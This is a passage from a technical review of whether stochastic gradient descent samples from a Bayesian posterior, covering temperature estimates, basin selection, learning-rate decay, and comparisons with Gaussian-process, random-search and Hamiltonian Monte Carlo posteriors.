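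The large network, a 64-channel ConvNet, fell between these cases. Near a point that fits every example, the size of individual gradients should shrink in proportion to the full gradient. In this network, it shrank only as the full gradient to the power 0.78. The exponent approached 1 when Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained on fewer images. With all 50,000 images, the temperature might therefore have eventually levelled off above zero. They say that finding out would take an impractical number of steps.

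The main problem with the test of free energy minimization is that it never compares SGD's distribution with one of a different shape, so it does not show that the distribution is Gibbs. For each learning rate η, Sadrtdinov and colleagues check that F is lower than it would be for the steady states at other learning rates. They note that setting τ = dU/dH satisfies the minimum condition by construction, so the test can fail only if τ does not rise with η.

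A quadratic bowl with constant noise shows how little the test requires. SGD's covariance is proportional to T, so the average excess loss is T Tr(C)/4 and the entropy is (d/2) log T plus a constant, where d is the number of weights. Dividing the changes gives

dU/dH = T Tr(C)/(2d).

For every noise covariance C, this slope rises with the learning rate, and F is lowest at the right learning rate. The slope is the average of the directional temperatures, which is also the temperature at which a Gibbs distribution would have the same average loss. In the two-weight example, it is 25.25T, halfway between 50T and 0.5T. SGD passes the test there, but its KL divergence is 1.6 nats, so its free energy is 1.6τ above the true minimum. Its distribution would have to be narrower in the sharp direction and wider in the flat one to reach that minimum.

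Estimating the entropy of tens of thousands of weights is also very difficult, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator may be biased in so many dimensions. They took 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of a single run, joined each to its 50 nearest neighbours, and added up the lengths of the connections. In their estimator, H is d times the logarithm of that total length, plus a constant. If the excess loss grows as the square of the distances, then dU/dH equals the excess loss times 2/d. On this reading, a temperature that falls to zero in an overparameterized network shows little more than that the loss falls to zero.

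The temperatures also come from a selected range of learning rates, which excludes those at which runs had not settled or had become close to a random walk. This left 18 of the 28 rates for the narrow ConvNet on CIFAR-10. For the wide one, 11 remained, covering only a fivefold range.

The variance of the loss would give a sharper test. In a Gibbs distribution, the variance of L equals τ² dU/dτ, so it can be predicted without free parameters once U and τ are known at several learning rates. In the two-weight example, the variance of SGD's loss is 1.96 times the predicted value, so this test would detect that the distribution has the wrong shape, which minimizing F over learning rates misses.

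### Scale-invariant networks as an ideal gas

Most practical training adds weight decay, which changes the temperature in networks with normalization layers. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) works out this change for a fully scale-invariant network, whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector and not on its length r.

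The gradient of such a network is perpendicular to the weights and shrinks as 1/r. By Pythagoras, every gradient step therefore makes the weight vector longer, while weight decay with coefficient ω makes it shorter. Let c be the gradient variance of one example in each direction along the sphere when r = 1. Noise adds about η²c(d − 1)/(Sr²) to r² at each step, weight decay removes 2ηωr², and the two balance when

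r⁴ = Tc(d − 1)/(2ω).

If the noise is isotropic along the sphere, the direction of the weights has a Gibbs distribution with τ = Tc/(2r²). Substituting the balanced radius gives

ω · r²/2 = ((d − 1)/2) · τ.

This has the form of the ideal gas law, in which pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature. Weight decay corresponds to pressure and r²/2 to volume.

In a scale-invariant network, the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay affects only the length of the weights, so changing its width does not change the Bayesian posterior over their directions. Under SGD, however, the temperature of the directions is proportional to √(Tω), so stronger weight decay raises it.

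The theory makes four testable predictions, and all of them held in simulations with three weights and artificial isotropic noise. The steady-state radius matched the formula. The steady states minimized a free energy that includes the pressure term, at least among the hyperparameters tried. The entropy obeyed

∂H/∂log η − ∂H/∂log ω = (d − 1)/2,

an example of what physicists call a Maxwell relation. It also stayed constant along a path of hyperparameters that corresponds to a gas exchanging no heat.

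Sadrtdinov and colleagues say that the assumption of isotropic noise fails in neural networks. They replace the loss in the Gibbs distribution with Chaudhari and Soatto's implicit potential Φ, and assume only that the total noise variance is the same at every point on the sphere. Since nobody has a formula for Φ in a deep network, they could test only the radius and the Maxwell relation. The substitution also removes the link to a posterior, because any density can be written as a Gibbs distribution for some Φ.

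They trained narrow versions of ResNet-18, with 43,692 weights, and of the ConvNet. The radius followed the formula closely except at large η and ω, where the formula was too low because it ignores the length of the full gradient. Adding that length brought it closer to the measurements. For the Maxwell relation, they fitted a quadratic surface to the estimated entropies and found these maximum errors:

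| Network and data | Fixed effective learning rate η/r² | Fixed learning rate η |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.5% | 17.6% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.0% | 23.3% |

Neither success is evidence of a Gibbs distribution. The radius depends on the average squared length of the gradient steps and not on how the weights are distributed over the sphere. The Maxwell relation follows from the rescaling symmetry alone. If we multiply the weights by s and η by s², and divide ω by s², the gradients shrink by a factor of s, so the new run is an exact copy of the old one, magnified s times. Its entropy is higher by (d − 1) log s, while log η has risen by 2 log s and log ω has fallen by 2 log s. The relation therefore holds for any steady state of a fully scale-invariant network, whatever the distribution's shape.

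The errors in the table must therefore come from the entropy estimates, the quadratic fit or runs that had not settled, so they can't be evidence against the relation. Sadrtdinov and colleagues report that the two largest errors occurred near the edges of the hyperparameter range, in cases where the average errors were 6.1% and 12.3%. They also attribute the errors to variation in the noise, but the symmetry argument shows that such variation can't break the relation.

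Their weaker assumption about the noise also failed, because the total noise variance changed with the hyperparameters, mainly with the product ηω. They therefore had to measure it separately for each setting before computing a temperature. That temperature did not always rise with the learning rate η. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ω = 0.1, it fell as η increased from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose. They suggest that SGD at such settings explores different regions of weight space.

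The theory fit less well for a more ordinary ResNet-18, which was trained with data augmentation and had 1,600 weights, out of 176,152, that were not scale-invariant. Its radius was consistently larger than predicted, and the maximum error in the Maxwell relation was 8.6%. According to Sadrtdinov and colleagues, Fioresi and colleagues instead gave each layer its own temperature, computed from the kinetic energy of the layer's weights, and found that these temperatures depend on the hyperparameters in a more complicated way than η/S.

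A wider ResNet-18 that could fit every training image reached a steady state only at the three largest effective learning rates. At smaller rates, the loss and the gradient noise were still falling when training ended, so those runs had no steady state yet that a temperature could describe.

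## Choosing between basins, and how long it takes

When a loss has several separate minima, each has a basin, the region from which gradient descent leads to it. SGD may reach a local steady state inside one basin fairly quickly. To sample from a posterior, it would also have to divide its time between basins in proportion to their posterior probability, which requires repeatedly crossing the barriers between them. *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) works out how SGD at a constant learning rate would divide its time if it ran forever.

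### The cost of going uphill

The diffusion equation is unreliable for studying barrier crossing, because its accuracy is guaranteed only over a fixed stretch of time, while the time SGD needs to cross a barrier grows exponentially as η shrinks. Azizian and colleagues therefore analyse the discrete chain with large-deviation theory, which estimates the probabilities of very rare events. They assign every path through weight space a number called its action, which is zero for paths that follow the gradient downhill, and show that SGD stays close to a given path with a probability of about exp(−action/η).

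Suppose first that the minibatch gradient has Gaussian noise with the same variance v in every direction and at every w. The cost of a path w(t) is then

∫ |dw/dt + ∇L|² / (2v) dt.

The uphill path that minimizes the integral is gradient descent in reverse, dw/dt = ∇L. Along this path the integrand is 2|∇L|²/v and the loss rises at the rate |∇L|², so the integral for a climb of height ΔL is 2ΔL/v.

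To rank the basins, we start with the critical sets of the loss, which are the connected sets of points where the gradient is zero (minima, saddles and maxima). We choose one set and draw one arrow out of each of the others, so that every chain of arrows ends at the chosen set. We weight each arrow by how unlikely SGD is to follow the most likely path between the two sets it joins. The smallest possible total weight is the energy E of the chosen set, which roughly measures how hard it is to get there from everywhere else.

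Azizian and colleagues' main theorem is that, for small η, the long-run probability of being near a critical set is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), where E is the set's energy. They also prove that SGD spends all but an exponentially small share of its time near the critical sets with the lowest energy, and that for every saddle or maximum there is some minimum that SGD visits exponentially more often.

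This resembles a Gibbs distribution at temperature η, but with E in place of L. Under uniform Gaussian noise, E equals 2L/v plus a constant, which recovers the isotropic benchmark with τ = ηv/2. Azizian and colleagues compare their prediction with 1,000 simulated samples on Himmelblau's function, a standard two-variable test problem. Its four minima have equal loss, so the simulation mainly tests whether the weights gather at minima, not how SGD ranks minima of different depths.

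### The shallower well can win

The noise can also vary with position. In an example with a single weight, the loss has two wells, whose bottoms lie 1 and 1.5 below the barrier between them. The batch size is fixed, and the minibatch gradient has variance 1 in the shallower well and 2 in the deeper one. The effective barrier to escape is twice the well's depth divided by the gradient variance, which is 2 × 1/1 = 2 for the shallower well and 2 × 1.5/2 = 1.5 for the deeper one.

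The shallower well has energy 1.5, the cost of reaching it from the deeper one, and the deeper well has energy 2. SGD therefore favours the shallower well by a factor of exp(0.5/η), and the one-dimensional density formula gives the same exponent. If the wells are equally wide, a Gibbs distribution puts more probability on the deeper one at every temperature, so a tempered posterior with a flat prior cannot match SGD for any β.

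| η | Odds for the shallower well | Steps to leave the shallower well | Steps to leave the deeper well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 to 1 | 22,000 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 150 to 1 | 5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 0.05 | 22,000 to 1 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ |

These figures leave out factors that depend on curvature, which matter less as η shrinks. At η = 0.05 and 1,000 steps a second, a run that starts in the deeper well would take about 340 years to reach the favoured well, and more than seven million years to leave it.

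Real networks could have such an imbalance. Azizian and colleagues consider noise whose variance is proportional to both the loss and the Hessian, following measurements by Mori and colleagues. In one dimension, if the variance is κaL, where a is the curvature at the minimum, then climbing from loss L₀ to loss L₁ costs

(2/(κa)) log(L₁/L₀).

The difficulty of escaping a basin is inversely proportional to its curvature but grows only logarithmically with the height of the barrier, so flatness matters more than depth. Azizian and colleagues prove that a minimum can have the lowest energy without having the lowest loss, provided the noise near it is weak enough compared with the noise elsewhere.

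### Where the theorems stop applying

All four theorems assume that the noise covariance is positive definite, meaning that there is some noise in every direction, at every w. But as earlier sections showed, the noise vanishes at minima that fit all the training data, can vanish along the flat directions of other degenerate minima, and never covers every direction when a network has more weights than training examples. In the logarithmic formula, the barrier to leaving a minimum becomes infinite as L₀ goes to zero, so SGD cannot leave a minimum that fits every example.

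The main theorem also requires a path of finite action between any two critical sets. Minibatch noise from a finite dataset is bounded, so such a path may not exist. In the two-example dataset of the first section, the noise is ±2 and the slope is 2w, so no sequence of batches can carry the weight from the minimum past 1. If the walls of a well are steeper than the most extreme batch can overcome, a run with small steps will never leave it.

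Another limitation is that the learning coefficient λ from singular learning theory doesn't appear in the energy. The theorems determine probabilities only up to a factor of exp(ε/η), where ε is a small tolerance, and this hides anything that varies as a power of η, including the volume of low-loss weights.

At realistic temperatures, λ could matter a great deal. Under a Gibbs distribution, a basin's probability includes a factor of τ^λ. At τ = 0.0005, lowering λ by 10 multiplies that probability by about 10³³, enough to offset a loss 0.04 higher. Ranking basins by energy is reliable only when η is small enough for energy differences to outweigh such factors.

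### Do training runs last long enough?

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) applies the Eyring–Kramers law to SGD. Under this law, the time to escape a basin grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the noise scale τ, so K steps are enough to cross barriers up to a height of roughly τ log K. With τ = 0.0005, SGD can cross a barrier of 0.007 in a million steps and 0.008 in ten million. Heavy-tailed noise is an exception, because a single large jump can clear a barrier of any height.

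Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, prove matching upper and lower bounds on how long SGD takes to reach the global minimum. The bounds have the form exp(E/η), where E now depends on the starting point. They tested this by running SGD 500 times at each of several learning rates on a function with three minima, starting near the middle one. The logarithm of the average time grew in proportion to 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one.

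Runs that first fell into the minimum on the far side, which is deeper than the middle one, dominated the average time because they had to climb back out. The expected time to reach the global minimum therefore depends on the reachable minimum that is hardest to escape, even if the direct route is easy.

Wide networks may have no such traps. Azizian and colleagues cite proofs that, under some conditions, a network has no bad local minima if one hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. Other work they cite shows that hidden layers of only about √n units can make the remaining bad minima arbitrarily shallow. Without bad minima the exponent is zero, and the time to the global minimum is no longer exponential in 1/η. (This still assumes noise in every direction.)

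However, the training loss can level off long before the distribution of the weights does. Tsipory and colleagues prove that under Langevin dynamics, the expected loss of a sufficiently wide network falls to a low level at a rate that doesn't depend on the temperature. Their proof does not rely on convergence to the Gibbs distribution, because the usual bounds on that convergence get exponentially worse as the temperature drops.

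Language models often see each training example about once, which limits the time further. One pass takes n/S steps, and each step lasts a time η, so the whole run lasts nT. In the isotropic benchmark β = 2/(nTc), so

nT = 2/(βc).

At the temperature of the ordinary posterior, with c = 1, a single pass lasts 2 units of time. Along a direction with curvature a, a fraction exp(−2a) of the initial displacement from the minimum remains after the pass, so the parameters hardly move along directions with curvature well below 0.5. At β = 0.04 the pass lasts 50 units, which is long enough for substantial movement along directions with curvature above about 0.02. At the ordinary posterior's temperature, a single pass with a constant learning rate cannot bring the flat directions to equilibrium.

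The evidence on what noise does in this setting is indirect. Corlouer and colleagues describe single-pass experiments by Vyas and colleagues with convolutional networks and transformers. Networks that switched from high to low noise partway through training converged to the same solution as networks with low noise throughout. Corlouer and colleagues found something similar in deep linear networks, where minibatch noise slowed learning but did not change the order in which the network learned the singular directions of its target. If this holds for large language models, minibatch noise has little influence on which function they learn, although it could still change the weights in ways that don't affect the function.

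### Flat minima and freezing

Researchers have long argued that SGD favours flat minima because its noise is stronger in sharp ones. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama argued in 2020 that this preference is exponential, and the cost formula shows why. If the one-example gradient variance in each well equals its curvature a, the escape time grows as exp(2ΔL/(Ta)). Suppose two wells are each 0.005 deep, with curvatures 1 and 4, and T = 0.001. The exponents are 10 and 2.5, which favours the flatter well by a factor of about e^7.5, or 1,800. A Gibbs distribution at low temperature would favour it only 2 to 1. With this kind of noise, SGD therefore favours flat minima far more strongly than a posterior does.

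*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives a similar preference but measures sharpness relative to the Fisher matrix G, as the trace of G⁻¹A. If the statistical model is correct and there is plenty of data, G and A are nearly equal at the true weights. The trace is then about the number of weights, whatever the curvature, so this measure can rank minima only where G and A differ.

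These arguments assume that runs keep moving between basins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured when this movement stops. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with SGD and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint they continued with full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise and so settles in whichever basin the weights already occupy. They treated two continuations as ending in the same basin if their networks misclassified nearly the same test images.

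Runs continued from early checkpoints ended in different valleys, and later checkpoints led to flatter valleys with lower test loss. After a certain point, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, all continued runs produced similar networks. In most settings, this point came no later than when training accuracy first reached 100%.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, running 20 copies from the same initial weights at each setting. A larger T generally delayed freezing, with time measured as η times the number of steps. It also made the endpoints more spread out and flatter on average, although test accuracy hardly changed.

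Comparing errors instead of weights avoids treating two networks as different when they differ only by a swap of hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged. But it also misses movement between basins that compute nearly the same function, so freezing in this sense means that the function has settled, though the weights may still be moving.

To explain the results, Yang and colleagues analyse a model with two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other, and noise proportional to the Hessian. As training proceeds, both valleys become flatter and the barrier between them rises. At any given stage, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley. But it also keeps the weights moving between valleys until a later stage, when the preference is stronger, and this second effect is larger. The probability of ending in each valley is approximately its steady-state probability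 when the weights stop moving between them. If real networks behave like this, the final basin depends on conditions partway through training, not on the stationary distribution at the end.

### Lowering the learning rate

Practitioners usually reduce the learning rate during training, which freezes SGD in one basin even if the barriers stay the same. If η goes to zero at a suitable rate, SGD converges to a single critical set with probability one. Azizian and colleagues note that its limit then depends on the starting point, and they know of no result that quantifies the limiting distribution.

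The two-well example gives an estimate. While η is large, the weight hops often enough to keep the stationary odds. If the easier exit costs b, hopping stops when exp(b/η) reaches about K, the number of steps the run spends near that learning rate. This happens at η = b/log K. If the energies differ by ΔE, the odds at that moment are

exp(ΔE/η) = K^(ΔE/b).

With noise of variance 1 in both wells, the shallower well is easier to leave, so b = 2 and ΔE = 1. The odds are √K, which after a million steps is 1,000 to 1 in favour of the deeper well. If the variance is 1 in the shallower well and 2 in the deeper one, b = 1.5 and ΔE = 0.5. The odds are then the cube root of K, which after a million steps is 100 to 1 in favour of the shallower well.

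The uniform case shows why learning-rate decay can speed up optimization so much. Suppose the loss is a sum of d such two-well problems, one for each weight. For every weight to end in the right well, the odds for each must be much larger than d, which takes on the order of d² steps. With a constant rate η, keeping the total excess loss below ε requires η of order ε/d, and leaving even one wrong well then takes a time exponential in d/ε.

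Ozgul and colleagues study losses that, after a rotation, split into a sum of terms that each depend on a bounded number of weights. They prove that, under their assumptions, SGD with a decaying learning rate comes within ε of the minimum loss with probability at least 2/3 after a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. For some of these losses, SGD with any constant learning rate of order ε/d needs a number of steps exponential in d.

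In their proof, each phase ends close to its stationary distribution, which is a good starting point for the next, slightly colder phase. The run therefore never has to cross a high barrier at a low temperature. But they assume that SGD has isotropic Gaussian noise and that its convergence rate is related to that of Langevin dynamics. If the noise varies between wells, the same slow decay can lead to the wrong minimum, as in the second case above.

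### What an endpoint is a draw from

At a learning rate close to zero, the stationary distribution of a constant-rate run, if it exists, is concentrated almost entirely in the basins of lowest energy. An actual run whose learning rate decays to that level ends in the basin where it froze at a higher rate. If η was never large enough for the run to change basins, it ends in the basin where it started. Endpoints vary between runs because the initial weights and the batches drawn before freezing are random.

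The weights also freeze at different times in different directions within the basin. In sharp directions they keep up with the falling learning rate and end almost exactly at the minimum. Suppose η falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over 100,000 steps. The step sizes add up to 5,000 units of time, so in directions with curvature well below 1/5,000, or 0.0002, the weights barely approach the minimum during the decay, and their final values still depend on earlier training.

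The deep linear networks of Corlouer and colleagues show the effect on a learned function in a setting with no choice between basins. Because each learned strength collapses onto the target's value without label noise, every run that finishes learning returns the same function, even at a constant learning rate. With label noise of variance σ², their formula for a network with N layers gives a strength near s a variance of about

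(TN/2) σ² s^(2−2/N).

Corlouer and colleagues describe this distribution as approximately Boltzmann (another name for Gibbs) at finite times, but this is true only of each direction separately. A Gibbs distribution in the loss would give every strength the same variance. In a two-layer network the variance is proportional to s, so a direction of strength 4 has four times the temperature of one of strength 1. As the learning rate goes to zero, the distribution becomes a point mass here too.

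In a network with many basins, no single temperature, and so no single β, would describe all the endpoints, even if the noise were isotropic. With v = 1 and a million steps near each learning rate, hopping over a barrier of height 1 stops once η falls to 0.145, and hopping over a barrier of height 0.1 stops once η falls to 0.0145. The odds between basins separated by the higher barrier therefore reflect a temperature ten times as high as the odds between basins separated by the lower one.

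## Comparing the functions SGD finds with posterior samples

The weights SGD ends at can be poor samples from the posterior over weights even when the functions they compute are good samples from the posterior over functions, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Reordering the hidden units, for example, changes the weights but not the function. If the posterior for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units is restricted to one ordering of the units in each layer, the KL divergence from the restricted posterior to the full one is zero over functions, but over weights it is the logarithm of the number of orderings, about 12,000 nats.

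Grouping weights by the function they compute can lower the KL divergence between SGD's distribution and the posterior, but never raise it. If the two distributions differ over functions, they must therefore also differ over weights, but agreement over functions is only weak evidence that they agree over weights. Equal test accuracy is even weaker evidence, since two networks can make the same number of errors on different inputs.

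### Posterior samples without a stationary distribution

In one case, training produces exact posterior samples even though the weights stop moving. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof of this by Matthews and colleagues for linear regression with more weights than examples, noiseless labels, and initial weights drawn from a Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so training never moves the weights in any direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. If gradient descent converges, it therefore ends at the closest point to its start that fits the training data exactly.

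The perfect solutions form a plane in weight space, so training projects the initial weights onto that plane. Bayes' rule here conditions on the plane, which for a round Gaussian gives the same distribution as projecting onto it. Minibatch gradients are also combinations of training inputs, so the argument covers SGD. All the randomness in the final weights comes from the starting point, and gradient noise and temperature don't affect it.

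The argument fails when the output is not linear in the weights, so for ordinary networks the comparison has to be experimental.

### A million trained networks

For each function f that fits a training set S perfectly, Mingard and colleagues compared P_SGD(f|S), the probability that training ends at f, with P_B(f|S), the posterior probability of f. They defined a function by the labels it gives to a small test set. With two classes and 100 test images, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

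To estimate P_SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment from random initial weights and counted how often each labelling appeared. They normally stopped each run after the first epoch with 100% training accuracy. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 45,000 film reviews, and 301 radar measurements of the ionosphere. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each had 10,000 training images sorted into two classes. The architectures were fully connected networks, convolutional networks and an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time.

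Sampling the posterior of a real network directly would have taken too much computation. Instead, they used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. With squared error, they could sample its posterior and count labellings as before. With cross-entropy, they needed a further approximation to calculate each labelling's probability.

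The main experiment used a fully connected network with two layers of 1,024 units, trained on MNIST with squared error. It compared a million SGD runs with a million posterior samples. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each distribution, and the probabilities the two methods gave each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

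The match was also good for other architectures and optimizers, though less close with cross-entropy, perhaps because of the extra approximation. It improved as the MNIST training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, but largely broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the labels. The functions found by both methods then held 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at them. Average test error was 13.4% for the optimizer and 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

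The choice of optimizer and its settings also mattered. With Adam and cross-entropy on MNIST, average test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, close to the result at 128, where T is the same. With squared-error loss, larger batches generalized better. Adam and Adagrad found similar distributions of functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size or optimizer, so these effects must come from training. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order, which is fair given that posterior probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, but the error rate still more than doubled between batch sizes of 32 and 512.

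### What the Gaussian process leaves open

This design compares only functions, and only on about 100 inputs. A Gaussian process has no finite set of weights, so the comparison cannot show whether SGD visits the right region of weight space or finds minima with the right learning coefficient λ. The Gaussian process posterior is also that of an infinitely wide network, whose internal features do not adapt to the data as a finite network's can. A close match makes it plausible that SGD and the finite network's posterior favour the same functions, but a mismatch could be due to either SGD or the Gaussian process approximation.

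Such approximations can miss functions that SGD finds. The neural tangent kernel, for example, describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitesimal steps. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples from this limit, and the functions in them accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability, even though the average test error was close to SGD's.

The comparison also provides little evidence about temperature. In the cross-entropy experiments, the likelihood was 1 for a function that fits every training label and 0 otherwise. Raising 0 or 1 to the power β changes nothing, so every tempered posterior is the same distribution. With squared error, the likelihood was Gaussian, and its assumed noise level does matter. The agreement also doesn't suggest that SGD had reached a stationary distribution, since most runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data. Mingard and colleagues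 think a non-equilibrium explanation may be more relevant, namely that functions that occupy a large volume of weight space also tend to attract a large share of starting points.

Part of the agreement could have a simpler cause. Mingard and colleagues found that, for both SGD and the posterior, errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of several errors occurring together was close to the product of the individual error rates. Agreement over 10³⁰ functions therefore follows largely from agreement over 100 error rates, most of them near zero. If SGD and the posterior have high error rates on the same few images, they will rank the common functions similarly.

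The tails of SGD's distribution over functions remain unmeasured. A million training runs probably couldn't distinguish a function with a probability of 10⁻⁹ from one with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, because neither would be likely to appear. Mingard and colleagues could calculate posterior probabilities for functions with many errors, but could only conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall in the same way. Larger test sets make the problem worse, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed.

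### Networks found by random search

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the Gaussian process by drawing random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, a method they call guess-and-check. With few training examples, these networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalize well because, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy more volume.

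Guess-and-check samples exactly from the posterior of the finite network under the 0–1 likelihood, but the published comparisons test only predictive accuracy. The method is also limited to tiny datasets because a random network rarely fits every label. If the labels were coin flips, it would match 32 of them about once in four billion tries.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent match between SGD and guess-and-check to a poor choice of initial weights. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 images. With the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues used, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard initial weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's stayed about the same.

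The scale of the weights explains the difference. Multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant doesn't change which class the network predicts, so the scale doesn't affect guess-and-check. With SGD, large initial weights produce confident predictions. Once these are all correct, the gradients are tiny and training almost stops while the decision boundary is still close to some examples.

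Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. This directly tests whether SGD leaves the 0–1 posterior unchanged. If it did, running SGD from posterior samples would produce posterior samples, with the same average accuracy.

The 0–1 posterior, however, treats all perfect classifiers alike, whereas the cross-entropy posterior favours confident ones. A network that gives each of 16 correct labels a probability of 0.6 has a likelihood about 3,500 times lower than one that gives each a probability near 1. Some of SGD's advantage could therefore come from the loss it minimizes rather than from a departure from that loss's posterior.

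### More data, and conflicting results

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) extended the comparison to 600 training images in ten classes, far more than guess-and-check can handle. They used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1, and estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their Wang–Landau algorithm takes a random walk through weight space and penalizes accuracy combinations it has already visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how common each one is.

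The table shows test accuracy on MNIST for the smallest of the three architectures. "Random" is the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training images.

| Training images | Random | Minibatch training | Full-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Across all three architectures and both datasets (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST), the gap between random networks and minibatch training fell from 17–27 percentage points at 30 images to 7–12 points at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data increases, which would reconcile the earlier studies.

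The trend is less clear than that conclusion suggests. From 300 to 600 images, the gap to minibatch training widened in three of the six cases. Gaps in percentage points also tend to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, random networks made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training at 30 images, but 1.9 to 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell.

Full-batch training beat minibatch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Whatever makes trained networks better than random ones here, minibatch noise cannot be the main cause. (Both kinds of training used Adam with a method adapted to binary weights, so neither is plain SGD.)

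Other recent work finds the opposite ranking. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined Wang–Landau sampling with molecular dynamics to study continuous weights. In the version published in 2026, they report that the low-loss states with the largest volume generally predict better than networks trained with methods such as SGD, especially when the networks are narrow. Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples this advantage disappears when the network is wide enough.

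The effects of width and depth on random networks that fit the data also vary between studies. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves results for matrix factorization, in which a product of weight matrices must reconstruct a matrix from partial information.

| Study | Wider random networks | Deeper random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 images | About the same | Worse |
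| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, matrix factorization | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues, up to 600 images | Better in five of six cases | Mixed |

Peleg and Hein found that SGD, by contrast, improved with width, so in their setting volume cannot explain why wider networks generalize better. The 2025 theorem is the first known proof of a case in which random search generalizes worse than gradient descent, so the volume hypothesis cannot hold for every architecture.

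Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, started from a trained network and estimated the prior probability of the surrounding weights that give nearly the same predictions. This measures the volume of that region of weight space at a fixed tolerance, which λ does not. For a language model with 31 million weights, they put the probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

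Networks that had overfitted had smaller neighbourhoods, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the study measures the volume around endpoints, not how often training reaches each region, so it doesn't show that volume and frequency are proportional. The volume is also difficult to estimate. The simplest version of the method usually gives estimates that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude, and the improved version's estimates may still be too low. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. They endorse the weaker claim that volume determines the choice between basins, but that SGD's distribution within each basin differs from the posterior.

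Networks that predict equally well can still respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic, some trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and others sampled from high-volume states. After both kinds had memorized new, noisy data, test accuracy on the original task was about 75% for the AdamW networks and 95% for the sampled ones. Comparing the networks' functions before this second stage would not have revealed the difference.

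### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples the posterior of a finite network using its actual loss. It treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion under the gradient of the log posterior. A final accept-or-reject step corrects for simulation errors. HMC converges to the exact posterior if run for long enough.

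In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 specialized processors. They collected 240 samples from each of three independent chains for a 20-layer network trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, which took as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD. They averaged the samples' predictions and compared them with those of other methods, on ordinary test images and on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects.

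| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
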